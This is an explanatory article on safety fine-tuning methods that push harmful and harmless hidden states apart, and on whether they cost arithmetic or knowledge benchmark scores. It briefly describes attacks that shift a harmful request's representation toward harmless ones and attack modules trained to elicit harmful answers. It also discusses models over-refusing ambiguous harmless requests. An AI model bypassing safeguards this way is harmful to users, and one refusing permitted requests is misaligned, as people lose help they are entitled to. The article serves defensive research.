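# Does sharpening concept separation inside language models cost general capability? The evidence from GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval

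## What does it mean to sharpen concept separation, and what would count as a cost?

Concept separation is the degree to which a language model's internal states differ between two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless requests. Several research groups now train models to increase it, mostly for safety. A chat model that refuses to explain bomb-making must represent the request as harmful, and attackers have found ways to shift that representation toward the harmless side. A wider gap should make this harder. *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* (Zhao, Wang and Shen, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method based on this idea and reports that safety improved substantially while general capabilities stayed comparable. The claim about capabilities is hard to establish because a model uses one set of weights for everything it does, so a change aimed at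 harmful requests could also disturb its algebra or its knowledge of law.

### Hidden states and concept directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information to the list, some of it drawn from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, likens the list, as it passes through the layers, to a program's intermediate memory.

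To study a whole prompt, researchers often take the hidden state of its final token, because only that state is computed from the entire prompt. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), a paper on alignment training, does this. Other papers average the hidden states of all the tokens.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the hidden states (8, 5) and (2, 7), and two harmless prompts give (1, 4) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (3, 4). Taking this "difference in means" is a standard way to find a *concept direction*, along which examples of a concept differ from examples without it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to find a direction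 that controls refusal. It notes that the vector's length is also meaningful, since it is the distance between the two means, which here is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a hidden state's two numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results gives its position along the concept direction. The harmful prompts are at 8.8 and 6.8 and the harmless ones at 3.8 and 1.8, so this direction separates the two groups. The groups overlap on the first coordinate alone, where the harmful prompts are at 8 and 2 and the harmless ones at 1 and 3.

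Two groups can overlap in most directions and still separate cleanly along one, which may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, found that a simple linear classifier applied to one layer of an unmodified model can tell safe text from unsafe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. Both observations could be right. The 2025 paper also concludes that defences which filter out harmfulness will probably reduce usefulness by a comparable amount, but geometry alone cannot settle whether they will.

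### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure of separation is the distance between the group means. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four models on mathematics and programming, then divided the distance after training by the distance before. A ratio below 1 means the groups moved closer together. For refusal in one 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.87 when training only weakly penalised drift from the original model, and 0.92 under stronger penalties.

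The distance between the group means tells us little unless we know how scattered each group is, so many papers divide it by the spread within the groups. In the example, every prompt is 1 unit from its group's mean along the concept direction, so the means are 5 spreads apart. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's *d* or d′ ("d-prime"). *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the average distance of a hidden state from its own group's mean, which counts scatter in every direction. For the same four points, that average is about 2.7, so the ratio is 1.9 instead of 5. Real hidden states can scatter in thousands of dimensions, so figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

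The third measure is how well a linear classifier separates the groups on prompts it was not fitted on. Papers report its accuracy or its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

Classifier scores have a ceiling, and safety concepts often sit close to it. Take two equally large, bell-shaped groups on a line, with the classifier's cut-off halfway between them:

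| | Distance between means | Spread within groups | Distance ÷ spread | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 1 | 6 | 99.87% | 0.99999 |
| Groups pushed apart | 12 | 1 | 12 | 100.00% | 1.00000 |
| Every hidden state doubled | 12 | 2 | 6 | 99.87% | 0.99999 |

In the second row, the distance has doubled and accuracy has risen by about an eighth of a percentage point. On a test of 500 prompts, the classifier would probably make at most one mistake before the change and none after it. In the third row, the distance has also doubled, but only because all the numbers are bigger, and the groups are no easier to tell apart.

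In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same insensitivity of AUC in real models, though there the groups moved closer together instead of apart. They fitted harmfulness classifiers on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer begins, AUC never fell below 0.981. Yet in the 84 versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points, d′ at that token had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original value.

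The measures can also rank models differently. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports a *d* of 3.23 and a classifier accuracy of 93.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 2.97 and 95.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. This reversal is weak, because the uncertainty intervals for *d* overlap and *d* describes a single direction while the classifier can use all of them, but it is still a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

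All three measures also depend on the prompts. Cao and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, and part of the near-perfect score came from that difference in source. The original models' AUC dropped to between 0.83 and 0.96 on requests from new sources, and it was between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful.

How far a method moves hidden states from their positions in the original model deserves the most attention when assessing cost. A classifier score near its ceiling will barely change even if the hidden states move a long way.

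### Separation training is not activation steering

*Separation training* is fine-tuning whose loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, directly pushes the hidden states of two concepts apart. For example, the method of Zhao and colleagues increases the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. It also adds a KL penalty, a term that grows as the changed model's next-token probabilities on harmless inputs diverge from the original's. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* starts from the finding that harmful prompts in other languages lie closer to harmless ones than harmful English prompts do, and uses that difference in separation as a training signal.

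Tan and colleagues add a similar term to quantization, the step that stores a model's numbers with fewer bits before deployment. They acknowledge that moving hidden states to separate them conflicts with preserving accuracy, which requires leaving them where they are. They therefore hold the harmless states in place and move only the harmful ones.

Ordinary safety training can also widen the gap. *f-GRPO and Beyond* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* offers a theoretical explanation. Here the wider gap is a by-product of training the model to give better answers.

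*Activation steering* changes a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The usual form, given in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), adds α times the concept direction to the hidden state, where α sets the steering strength. *IDEEA* (2026) points out that the standard version adds the same vector for every input.

Steering shifts every hidden state by the same amount, so the concepts stay the same distance apart at the layer where it is applied. In the four-point example, steering by 5 units along the concept direction adds (3, 4) to every point. The harmless mean moves from (2, 2) to (5, 6), where the harmful mean used to be, while the harmful mean moves to (8, 10), so the distance between them is still 5. Later layers do not respond in strict proportion to the shift, so the gap there may grow or shrink.

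Ablation, another common form of steering, subtracts each hidden state's component along the concept direction. In the example, all four positions along the line become zero and both means become (0.32, −0.24), so there is no longer any separation between them.

Steering can widen the gap between the two groups only if it treats them differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rule that uses a token's position along the direction to decide whether to intervene on it. Even such a rule narrows the gap if it only moves tokens from the unwanted side toward the wanted side.

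Researchers who study both concept separation and steerability use a different measure for each. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as how fast a model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength, then checks how well separation predicts it. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that greater separation (a larger d′) goes with a larger steering effect. Steering therefore tends to work better on concepts that are already well separated, but this does not mean that steering increases their separation.

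Evidence about steering therefore bears on separation training only indirectly. A steering experiment can show how far hidden states can move before performance on other tasks declines, but not what happens when fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for every other task. The two methods can overlap. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a fixed vector to the output of some layers is mathematically the same as editing one of their weights, the bias term. Most fine-tuning, however, changes far more than the bias term.

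### Capability cost and accuracy gap

*Capability cost* is the true loss of ability on tasks that the intervention was not supposed to affect. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can report the *accuracy gap*, which is the changed model's benchmark accuracy minus the original's, in percentage points. If the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the changed model answers 692, the accuracy gap is −0.8 points.

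The accuracy gap is a noisy estimate of part of the capability cost. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure, and so would another training run. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, and compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Capability scores may well vary less, but a single run still gives only one sample. The gap covers only part of the cost because any benchmark tests some abilities and omits others. A real loss can therefore leave the gap at zero, and chance alone can produce a gap of −1.

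Three benchmarks recur in this literature. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. AGIEval's questions come from exams written for people, such as college entrance and law school admission tests.

A claim that a method had "no cost" on such benchmarks raises three questions. The first is whether the measured gap was small. This is usually easy to check, although an average over several benchmarks can hide a drop on one behind a gain on another.

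*RARE* (2026) presents a steering method for models that route each token through only some of their sub-networks. The paper tested whether general capability survived on 228 MMLU questions, four from each subject, so each question is worth 0.44 points. A true loss of two points would amount to four or five questions, a difference that chance can easily hide.

In the original models that Cao and colleagues studied, the classifier at the last token before the answer flagged as harmful between 47% and 83% of the harmless requests written to look harmful. If separation training pushes everything on the harmful side further from the harmless side, the model might first get worse at answering requests like a nurse's question about lethal doses. Tests made of word problems or entrance exam questions would not detect that loss.

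## How do training methods push concepts apart and try to protect other abilities?

The loss in separation training usually has two parts. One rewards a wider gap between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text, and the other penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text, to protect general capability. Both parts are averages over a training set, so the choice of texts matters as much as the formulas.

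### A gap to widen and a penalty on drift

The plainest version is Embedding Space Separation (ES2), the method of Zhao and colleagues, which combines a wider gap with a KL penalty on harmless inputs. The simplest loss that fits this description is

loss = −‖a′ − b′‖ + λ · KL(p ‖ p′)

A prime marks values from the model in training. The vectors a′ and b′ are its mean hidden states for the harmful and harmless prompts, and ‖a′ − b′‖ is the distance between them. Because of the minus sign, a larger distance lowers the loss. The letters p and p′ are the next-token probabilities that the original model and the model in training assign on a harmless text. Researchers choose the weight λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

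KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / p′(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Training averages this value over many positions in many harmless texts.

Take again a harmful mean at (5, 6) and a harmless mean at (2, 2), which lie 5 units apart. Suppose training moves the harmful mean to (8, 10) and leaves the harmless mean alone. The distance becomes √(6² + 8²) = 10. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and that the probabilities change as follows on two harmless prompts:

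| | Original (A, B, C) | After training (A, B, C) | KL | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.0268 | A, then still A |
| Prompt 2 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.11 | 0.0002 | A, then B |

For prompt 1, the sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.027. With λ = 1 and prompt 1 as the only harmless text, the loss falls from −5 to about −9.97. λ would have to be nearly 190 for the penalty to cancel the gain from the wider gap. Distances and KL values have unrelated units, and the typical size of a hidden state varies between models and layers, so a λ that protects one model may be too weak for another.

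The table also shows why a benchmark score can change even when the KL value is small. The penalty on prompt 1 is more than a hundred times the penalty on prompt 2, but if the model always picks the most probable token, only its answer to prompt 2 changes. A KL penalty limits the average change in probabilities, while accuracy depends on whether a different answer becomes the most probable. This happens most easily on questions where the original model gave its top answers nearly equal probability.

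### Representation Bending

Circuit breakers, a 2024 method by Zou and colleagues, turned the hidden states of harmful text away from their original directions so that an attacked model would produce nonsense instead of harmful answers. As written in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), its loss also kept the hidden states of harmless text near their original positions but had no KL penalty.

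Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. Their method, RepBend, uses three kinds of training text: harmless prompts with ordinary answers, harmful prompts with refusals, and harmful prompts with harmful answers. They drew 10,000 samples each from UltraChat (general dialogue), WildGuardMix (a mixture of harmless and harmful requests) and WildJailbreak (harmful requests). An uncensored open model wrote the harmful answers for WildJailbreak.

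At each training step, the same text passes through the frozen original model and through the copy in training. Subtracting the original hidden states from the new ones shows how far training has moved them. The loss is

loss = ½‖s‖ − α‖u‖ − β · sim + γ · KL(p ‖ p′)

The vector s is the movement of hidden states on safe text (harmless conversations and refusals of harmful requests), and u is their movement on harmful prompts with harmful answers. The ½‖s‖ term keeps safe hidden states close to their original positions, while −α‖u‖ pushes harmful ones away from theirs. The quantity sim is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of harmful prompts, which is 1 when they all point the same way. Raising it steers harmful requests toward a single refusal-like direction instead of scattering them. The KL penalty uses the same safe text as s. In the main experiments, α was 0.5, β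 was 0.1 and γ was 0.3.

This formula measures how far harmful states have moved from where they started, not the distance between harmful and harmless text. If the harmless mean is at (2, 2) and the harmful mean starts at (5, 6), moving the harmful mean to (8, 10) doubles the gap, while moving it to (2, 2) closes the gap completely. The push-away term rewards both moves equally because each is a shift of 5 units.

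Yousefpour and colleagues ran 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through Llama 3 8B before and after training. They found that the two groups were further apart after training, especially in the later layers.

RepBend applies the push-away term from layer 20 onward, because a search over early, middle and late layers found the largest gain there. It applies the keep-close term at every layer. These choices determine which hidden states the loss is computed on, but they don't determine which weights change. RepBend trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's frozen weights, in every linear layer. A hidden state at layer 20 depends on all the layers before it, so training can move that state by changing the adapters in any of them.

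The push-away term also has no natural end, because the loss keeps falling as long as harmful states keep moving. The number of training steps therefore acts as another safety setting. Yousefpour and colleagues searched over step counts, learning rates, batch sizes and all three weights, and stopped after 300 steps for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B. They warn that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to these settings, especially the weights, so a good capability result at one setting is weak evidence about a neighbouring one.

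### A triplet loss and hard negatives

Simko and colleagues set out to fix both the missing comparison with harmless text and the endless push. Their method uses a triplet loss, a technique from face recognition that compares two distances and asks for one to exceed the other by a chosen margin. It has a harmful part and a harmless part:

harmful part = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

harmless part = max(0, d(g, g′) − d(g′, c) + n)

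Here h and h′ are the original and new hidden states of a harmful text, g and g′ are those of a harmless text, and c is the mean of the new harmful states in the current batch. The experiments used a balanced mix of straight-line and cosine distance for the distance function d, with margins m = 1,500 and n = 500. Training minimises 0.5 times the harmless part plus 0.4 times the harmful part plus 0.9 times a KL penalty on harmless text.

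The harmful part gathers harmful states around a common centre and moves them away from their old positions. The harmless part trains each harmless state to be closer to its old position than to the harmful centre. This comparison accounts for the distance between the two groups, which RepBend leaves out.

The margin, m, limits how far training pushes a harmful state. Suppose the state has moved from (5, 6) to (8, 10) and the new centre is also at (8, 10). The state is then at a straight-line distance of 0 from the centre and 5 from its original position, so the harmful part of the loss is max(0, 0 − 5 + m). If m is 5, this is zero and the push stops, whereas RepBend would keep rewarding further movement. The limit takes effect only if training reaches the margin, so a very large margin may never stop the push.

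The harmless part protects less than it may seem to. With straight-line distance, a harmless state can move any distance directly away from the harmful centre without penalty. Suppose the state starts at (2, 2) and the centre is at (8, 10). If the state stays put, it is 0 units from its old position and 10 from the centre, a difference of −10. If it moves one unit directly away from the centre, to (1.4, 1.2), it is 1 unit from its old position and 11 from the centre, so the difference is still −10. The real distance also has a cosine component, which makes the effect of such moves harder to work out, but the term still does not require harmless states to stay where they were.

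This fits the paper's stated aim. Simko and colleagues write that harmless hidden states need not all match exactly, but that the model's top-scoring next tokens on harmless text should stay close to the original's. That leaves the KL penalty to hold the outputs in place, which may be why its weight is three times the weight in RepBend:

| Setting | Yousefpour and colleagues | Simko and colleagues |
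|---|---|---|
| Source of harmless conversations | UltraChat and WildGuardMix | UltraChat |
| Source of harmful text | WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak |
| Layers for harmful states | 20 to the last | 20 to the last |
| Limit on the push | number of steps | margin and number of steps |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Training steps | 300 (Mistral) or 450 (Llama) | 1,100 |

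The weights are only roughly comparable, because the other terms in the two losses differ in size.

Chat models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so the hidden states from those requests are of little use for studying what happens when an attack succeeds. Simko and colleagues therefore create "hard negatives", harmful states that closely resemble harmless ones. They insert a small attack module between two layers and train it to make the model give harmful answers. The module distorts the hidden states passing through it, and the triplet loss treats the distorted states as further harmful examples. Every 30 steps, they replace the module with a new one at a random layer between 0 and 20. About 30% of the harmful states in training come from these attacks, and the rest from ordinary harmful text.

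Hard negatives teach the model to treat states that look almost harmless as harmful. This makes sense as a defence, since attackers aim for such states, but it may also make the model more likely to treat similar harmless requests as harmful. Simko and colleagues warn that their models may produce incoherent text after mistaking a harmless input for a harmful one.

### Rebuilding the relations between moral concepts

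The methods described so far divide text into two groups. In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) instead use many moral categories and degrees of membership in them. They constructed about 251,000 moral vectors to serve as the target, using the Social-Chemistry-101 dataset and prototype theory, a psychological account in which people organise a category around typical cases and judge other cases by how typical they are.

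In tests of 23 models, hidden states did not reflect the difference between opposed moral categories or how typical an example was of its category. Larger models did no better, and neither did models with other architectures or with explicit alignment training.

To change this in Qwen3-8B, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

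h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is one dictionary direction, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. For any given token, most of the strengths are zero. For example, if one feature were (0.6, 0.8) and another (1, 0), the hidden state (5, 6) would be 7.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that they could alter that concept without changing the rest of the hidden state.

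Li and colleagues isolated features with a single moral meaning and rebuilt the relations among them to match those among their moral vectors. In the target pattern of distances, theft should presumably lie far from generosity but fairly close to fraud, and a blatant theft should lie nearer the centre of its category than a borderline one. Matching this pattern could require moving some concepts closer together, whereas ES2 only widens a single gap. Li and colleagues report better moral reasoning and a 75% win rate in pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial benchmark.

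In a follow-up paper, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), Li, Teng and colleagues, an overlapping team, trained hidden states to match human moral categorisation without supervising the model's responses. They compared this method with standard alignment on the same 251,334 annotations, and the two had different effects. Standard alignment taught models to give the intended judgements but left their internal categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to attack. Training the hidden states improved explicit judgements less but improved resistance to attack more.

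Neither abstract describes a test of mathematics or general knowledge, or mentions a training term that protects those abilities. Working through single-meaning features might alone limit the damage, but only if unrelated tasks don't use those features.

### What the safeguards leave open

A KL penalty controls a model's outputs on the kind of text included in the average. Suppose one harmless training text in 1,000 is a long algebra problem, and training raises the KL value on those problems to 1 while leaving everything else unchanged. This is a large change, because a model that had been certain of the next token would now give it a probability of about 37%. Yet the average penalty would be 0.001, a small fraction of the 0.0268 on prompt 1 in the earlier example. If the training set contained no algebra, the same change would produce a penalty of zero.

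Skills share weights, so holding outputs steady on general conversation probably gives some protection to algebra too. How much has to be tested separately from the training loss, because a low KL value on UltraChat dialogues shows only that the model still responds to those dialogues much as before.

The penalty can also miss problems that arise when a model writes a long answer. RepBend and the triplet method compute it on prompts paired with ready-made answers, so the text before each token is always correct. When solving a word problem, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens. Suppose the changed model gives a 1% probability to a nonsense token that the original would never produce, and scales down all its other probabilities proportionally. The KL value is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, less than half the value for prompt 1. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities,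 a 100-token answer then has a 63% chance of containing at least one nonsense token. A model that always takes the most probable token would avoid this failure, but it could still go wrong where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

The keep-close term, which holds hidden states near their original values, is a stricter safeguard than a KL penalty where it applies. If every hidden state on a text stayed the same, the output would too, provided the final step that turns hidden states into probabilities did not change. A KL penalty allows hidden states to move as long as the output stays similar. But both terms are averages over selected texts, so neither measures changes on other texts.

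The choice of harmless text matters most near the border between harmful and harmless requests. Simko and colleagues took all of theirs from UltraChat, whose dialogues cover subjects such as art, history and technology and probably include few innocent requests that sound dangerous. Yousefpour and colleagues also included harmless requests from WildGuardMix, some of them written to resemble attacks, which should cover the border better. Neither choice guarantees that a model will keep its ability to do grade-school arithmetic.

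A model trained with RepBend can break on arithmetic even with both safeguards in place. Yousefpour and colleagues measured almost no loss on GSM8K, but when Simko and colleagues tested the public RepBend version of Llama 3 8B, its accuracy fell from 75% to 49%. In the two failed answers they printed, the model starts the calculation and then collapses into meaningless syllables, much like the garbled text RepBend sometimes produces in response to harmful requests. One of the problems is about a man who kills wolves and cougars, so the model might have mistaken it for a violent request. The other only asks for the number of insects in a garden, so that failure is hard to explain as a response to a borderline request. Two examples are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs.

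In the same tests, the public circuit-breaker model and the triplet models all kept their GSM8K scores, although only the triplet models had a KL penalty in their loss. These results give little support to the idea that the penalty determines whether a model keeps its general abilities. The models also differ in their distance functions, limits on movement and training data, among other things. Isolating the effect of a safeguard requires removing it while keeping everything else the same.

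### Training without the safeguard

Yousefpour and colleagues compared several values of γ, the weight of the KL penalty, in Llama 3 8B across six random combinations of the other settings. Without the penalty (γ = 0), the model complied with fewer of the requests in XSTest, which uses ambiguously worded prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. With a large γ, attacks on the model succeeded more often. The researchers therefore recommend a small but non-zero γ.

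This result is evidence that the penalty protects against needless refusals, but the setting that best preserves the original model also preserves some of its weakness to attack. The ablation measured attack success and refusals, not GSM8K or MMLU performance, so it does not show how the penalty affects mathematics or knowledge.

In a different kind of ablation, Simko and colleagues removed the comparison between harmless states and the harmful centre, then also removed the term that gathers harmless states together. Every version kept the KL penalty and stayed within about 1.5 points of the original on GSM8K and half a point on MMLU. The extra separation terms therefore did little visible damage with the penalty in place, but whether they would do more without it remains untested.

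The closest thing to a capability test without a safeguard comes from a rival method that Yousefpour and colleagues trained for comparison. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes harmful answers less probable and works on a model's outputs, not its hidden states. They trained it once with safe text, which it uses for a KL penalty, and once without. They then tested both versions on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10:

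| Model | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: NPO with safe text | MT-Bench: NPO without | MMLU: original | MMLU: NPO with safe text | MMLU: NPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.72 | 7.31 | 4.67 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.84 | 7.79 | 7.71 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 |

Removing the safe text seriously harmed Mistral but barely harmed Llama. Longer training may explain part of the difference, because NPO ran for 600 steps on Mistral and only 150 on Llama. Safe text also does not always help. With WHP, a method originally designed to make models forget specific subjects such as Harry Potter, Mistral scored 7.88 on MT-Bench without the safe text and 6.29 with it.

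The Mistral result for NPO also shows that testing only on MMLU can hide how much the safe text protects other abilities. Without the safe text, the grade for open-ended answers fell by more than a third, from 7.31 to 4.67, while MMLU fell by half a point.

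## Why might moving concepts apart damage unrelated abilities?

Separation training moves the hidden states that a language model also uses to do arithmetic, recall facts and choose words. This can damage an ability that depends on some of the same directions as the concept. Later layers may also process a moved state incorrectly, or receive a state unlike any they were trained on. The model may also treat a harmless question as a harmful one. Most of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from steering and from erasure, which removes a concept from the hidden states, so extending it to separation training is an inference.

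### Overlapping directions

Suppose a later layer detects an unrelated feature, such as "this number is a price", by measuring the hidden state's position along a vector of length one. This position is the feature's reading. How much an intervention changes the reading depends on the cosine between the feature's direction and the concept direction. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

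Suppose the cosine between a feature's direction and the concept direction is 0.3. Adding a vector along the concept direction shifts the feature's reading by 0.3 times the vector's length on every input, so a vector of length 5 shifts it by 1.5. Deleting the concept direction instead removes the feature vector's component along it. If the feature vector has length 1, that component is 0.3, and removing it leaves a squared length of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, a loss of 9%. The loss would be 1% at a cosine of 0.1 and 49% at 0.7.

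The same arithmetic applies to separation training if we idealise it as a stretch that multiplies every hidden state's component along the concept direction by 1 + k. This scales the gap between the two groups by the same factor, so setting k to 1 doubles the gap and setting it to −1 deletes the direction. For a hidden state that contains only the unrelated feature, doubling the gap raises that feature's reading by 9% and deletion lowers it by 9%. Real hidden states contain other features too. If a state lies 8.8 units along the concept direction, doubling the gap shifts the reading by 0.3 × 8.8, or about 2.6 units, even if the unrelated feature is absent. The largest errors should therefore appear on inputs that the model already represents as harmful.

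Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested how damage depends on overlap in a toy setting. They trained autoencoders, a type of small network, to compress colours into four numbers and then rebuild them. An extra training term pulled red toward the first of the four axes, using labels on about 83 examples, less than 0.1% of the training samples. They then deleted each colour's component along the red axis and measured the mean squared error of the rebuilt colours. The error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, while lime and purple stayed at 0. Across all the colours, the error increased with the square of the colour's similarity to red, which explained 95% of the variation on average over all 60 training runs. It explained 99% in the selected model, but the average is fairer because Fraser and Wielopolski had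 picked that model partly for its high score.

The square comes from the use of mean squared error. Deletion moves a state by a distance equal to its cosine with the red axis. If the rest of the network responds in proportion, the output error is proportional to that distance, and mean squared error squares it. A colour half as similar to red should then be damaged a quarter as much. The experiment used a similarity formula based on hue, saturation and brightness as a stand-in for the cosine inside the network. Nothing suggests that benchmark accuracy would follow the same law, because a benchmark marks each answer right or wrong.

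When the researchers deleted red permanently, by zeroing the weights connected to its axis, they also damaged cyan, which was less expected. The error for cyan rose by 0.34, about as much as for red. Cyan is red's opposite, and it had settled at the negative end of the same axis. The first kind of deletion had spared cyan, apparently because that method acts only on colours on red's side. The researchers also trained a new set of networks with extra terms that kept other colours off the axis. This protected cyan completely in the selected model, though results varied more between runs. An ability can therefore depend on a concept's direction either because it resembles the concept or because it lies opposite it.

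Concepts often overlap because they occur together in language. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) gives this as the main reason erasure is difficult. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses the example of a system that screens CVs. Removing gender from its representations can make it worse at recognising professions, since some are strongly associated with gender. By the same reasoning, chemistry, medicine and computer security seem more likely to overlap with harmfulness than grade-school arithmetic does.

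### Misreading information that is still there

Adding a fixed vector or stretching a direction loses no information, because anyone who knew the change could undo it. But it can still cause errors in later layers. Suppose a layer treats any reading above 2 as a price, and steering adds 1.5 to every reading. The layer will then treat any original reading above 0.5 as a price.

Holstege and colleagues prove a result that separates this kind of error from a real loss of information. They compare methods that delete the same direction but leave what remains in different places. Take the hidden state (1, 4) and the concept direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. One method moves the state to the nearest point with no component along the concept direction. Another slides it along the concept direction until its second coordinate is zero:

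| | Hidden state | First coordinate | 0.6 × second − 0.8 × first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 4) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Moved to the nearest point | (−1.28, 0.96) | −1.28 | 1.6 |
| Moved to the horizontal axis | (−2, 0) | −2 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the information that survives, which is the same in all three rows. However, an unretrained layer that reads only the first coordinate gets three different values. By the theorem, a linear classifier refitted after either deletion will make the same predictions, provided the refitting has a unique best solution and no penalty on the size of the weights. Without refitting, the classifier's predictions will typically differ between the two deletions. This matters for language models because refitting even the last layer is usually impractical.

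Separation training falls between these cases. Fine-tuning adjusts later layers while it moves the hidden states, so those layers can adapt to the new geometry, but only as far as the training texts require. If the harmless texts are general conversations, the layers may learn to process conversations correctly but still mishandle algebra. A short round of retraining on algebra should then restore most of the lost accuracy. Retraining would take longer if the information were gone, because the model would have to learn the skill again.

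### Hidden states outside their usual range

The hidden states that ordinary text produces fill only a small part of the space, and later layers have learned to handle that part. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) demonstrates the problem using questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" If a model arranges the days in a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the ring, where no day lies. Steering along the curved path gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering along the straight line.

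According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be at least as large in magnitude as the hidden state it is added to.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this damage in two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each prompt they took two suitable answers, one expressing a target concept and one expressing its opposite, and added the probabilities the model gave them, a sum they call utility. Utility falls when the model starts to favour nonsense, though it would also fall if the model favoured a third good answer. It peaked when the intervention's strength was near zero and declined as the intervention grew in either direction. The pattern was much the same for added vectors, LoRA adapters and direct changes to the weights, so it is relevant to fine-tuning.

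Xu and colleagues explain the decline with a "validity" factor that shrinks as a state leaves its usual range:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the strength of the intervention, m₀ is the strength at which validity is highest, and L and p set how quickly validity falls. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.94 at a strength of 0.5, 0.8 at 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. On this account, a small push barely reduces validity, so a test at low strength is weak evidence about the effect of a push four times as large.

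The formula fitted the measured utility very closely, with R² of at least 0.96 in every setting, but this is weaker support than it looks because the curve has eight adjustable numbers, enough to fit most smooth humps. These are separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, plus two further constants. Xu and colleagues also assume that the concept direction has almost no direct overlap with utility. An intervention that disturbed many overlapping features might produce a similar hump, because a reading can be wrong by being too high or too low.

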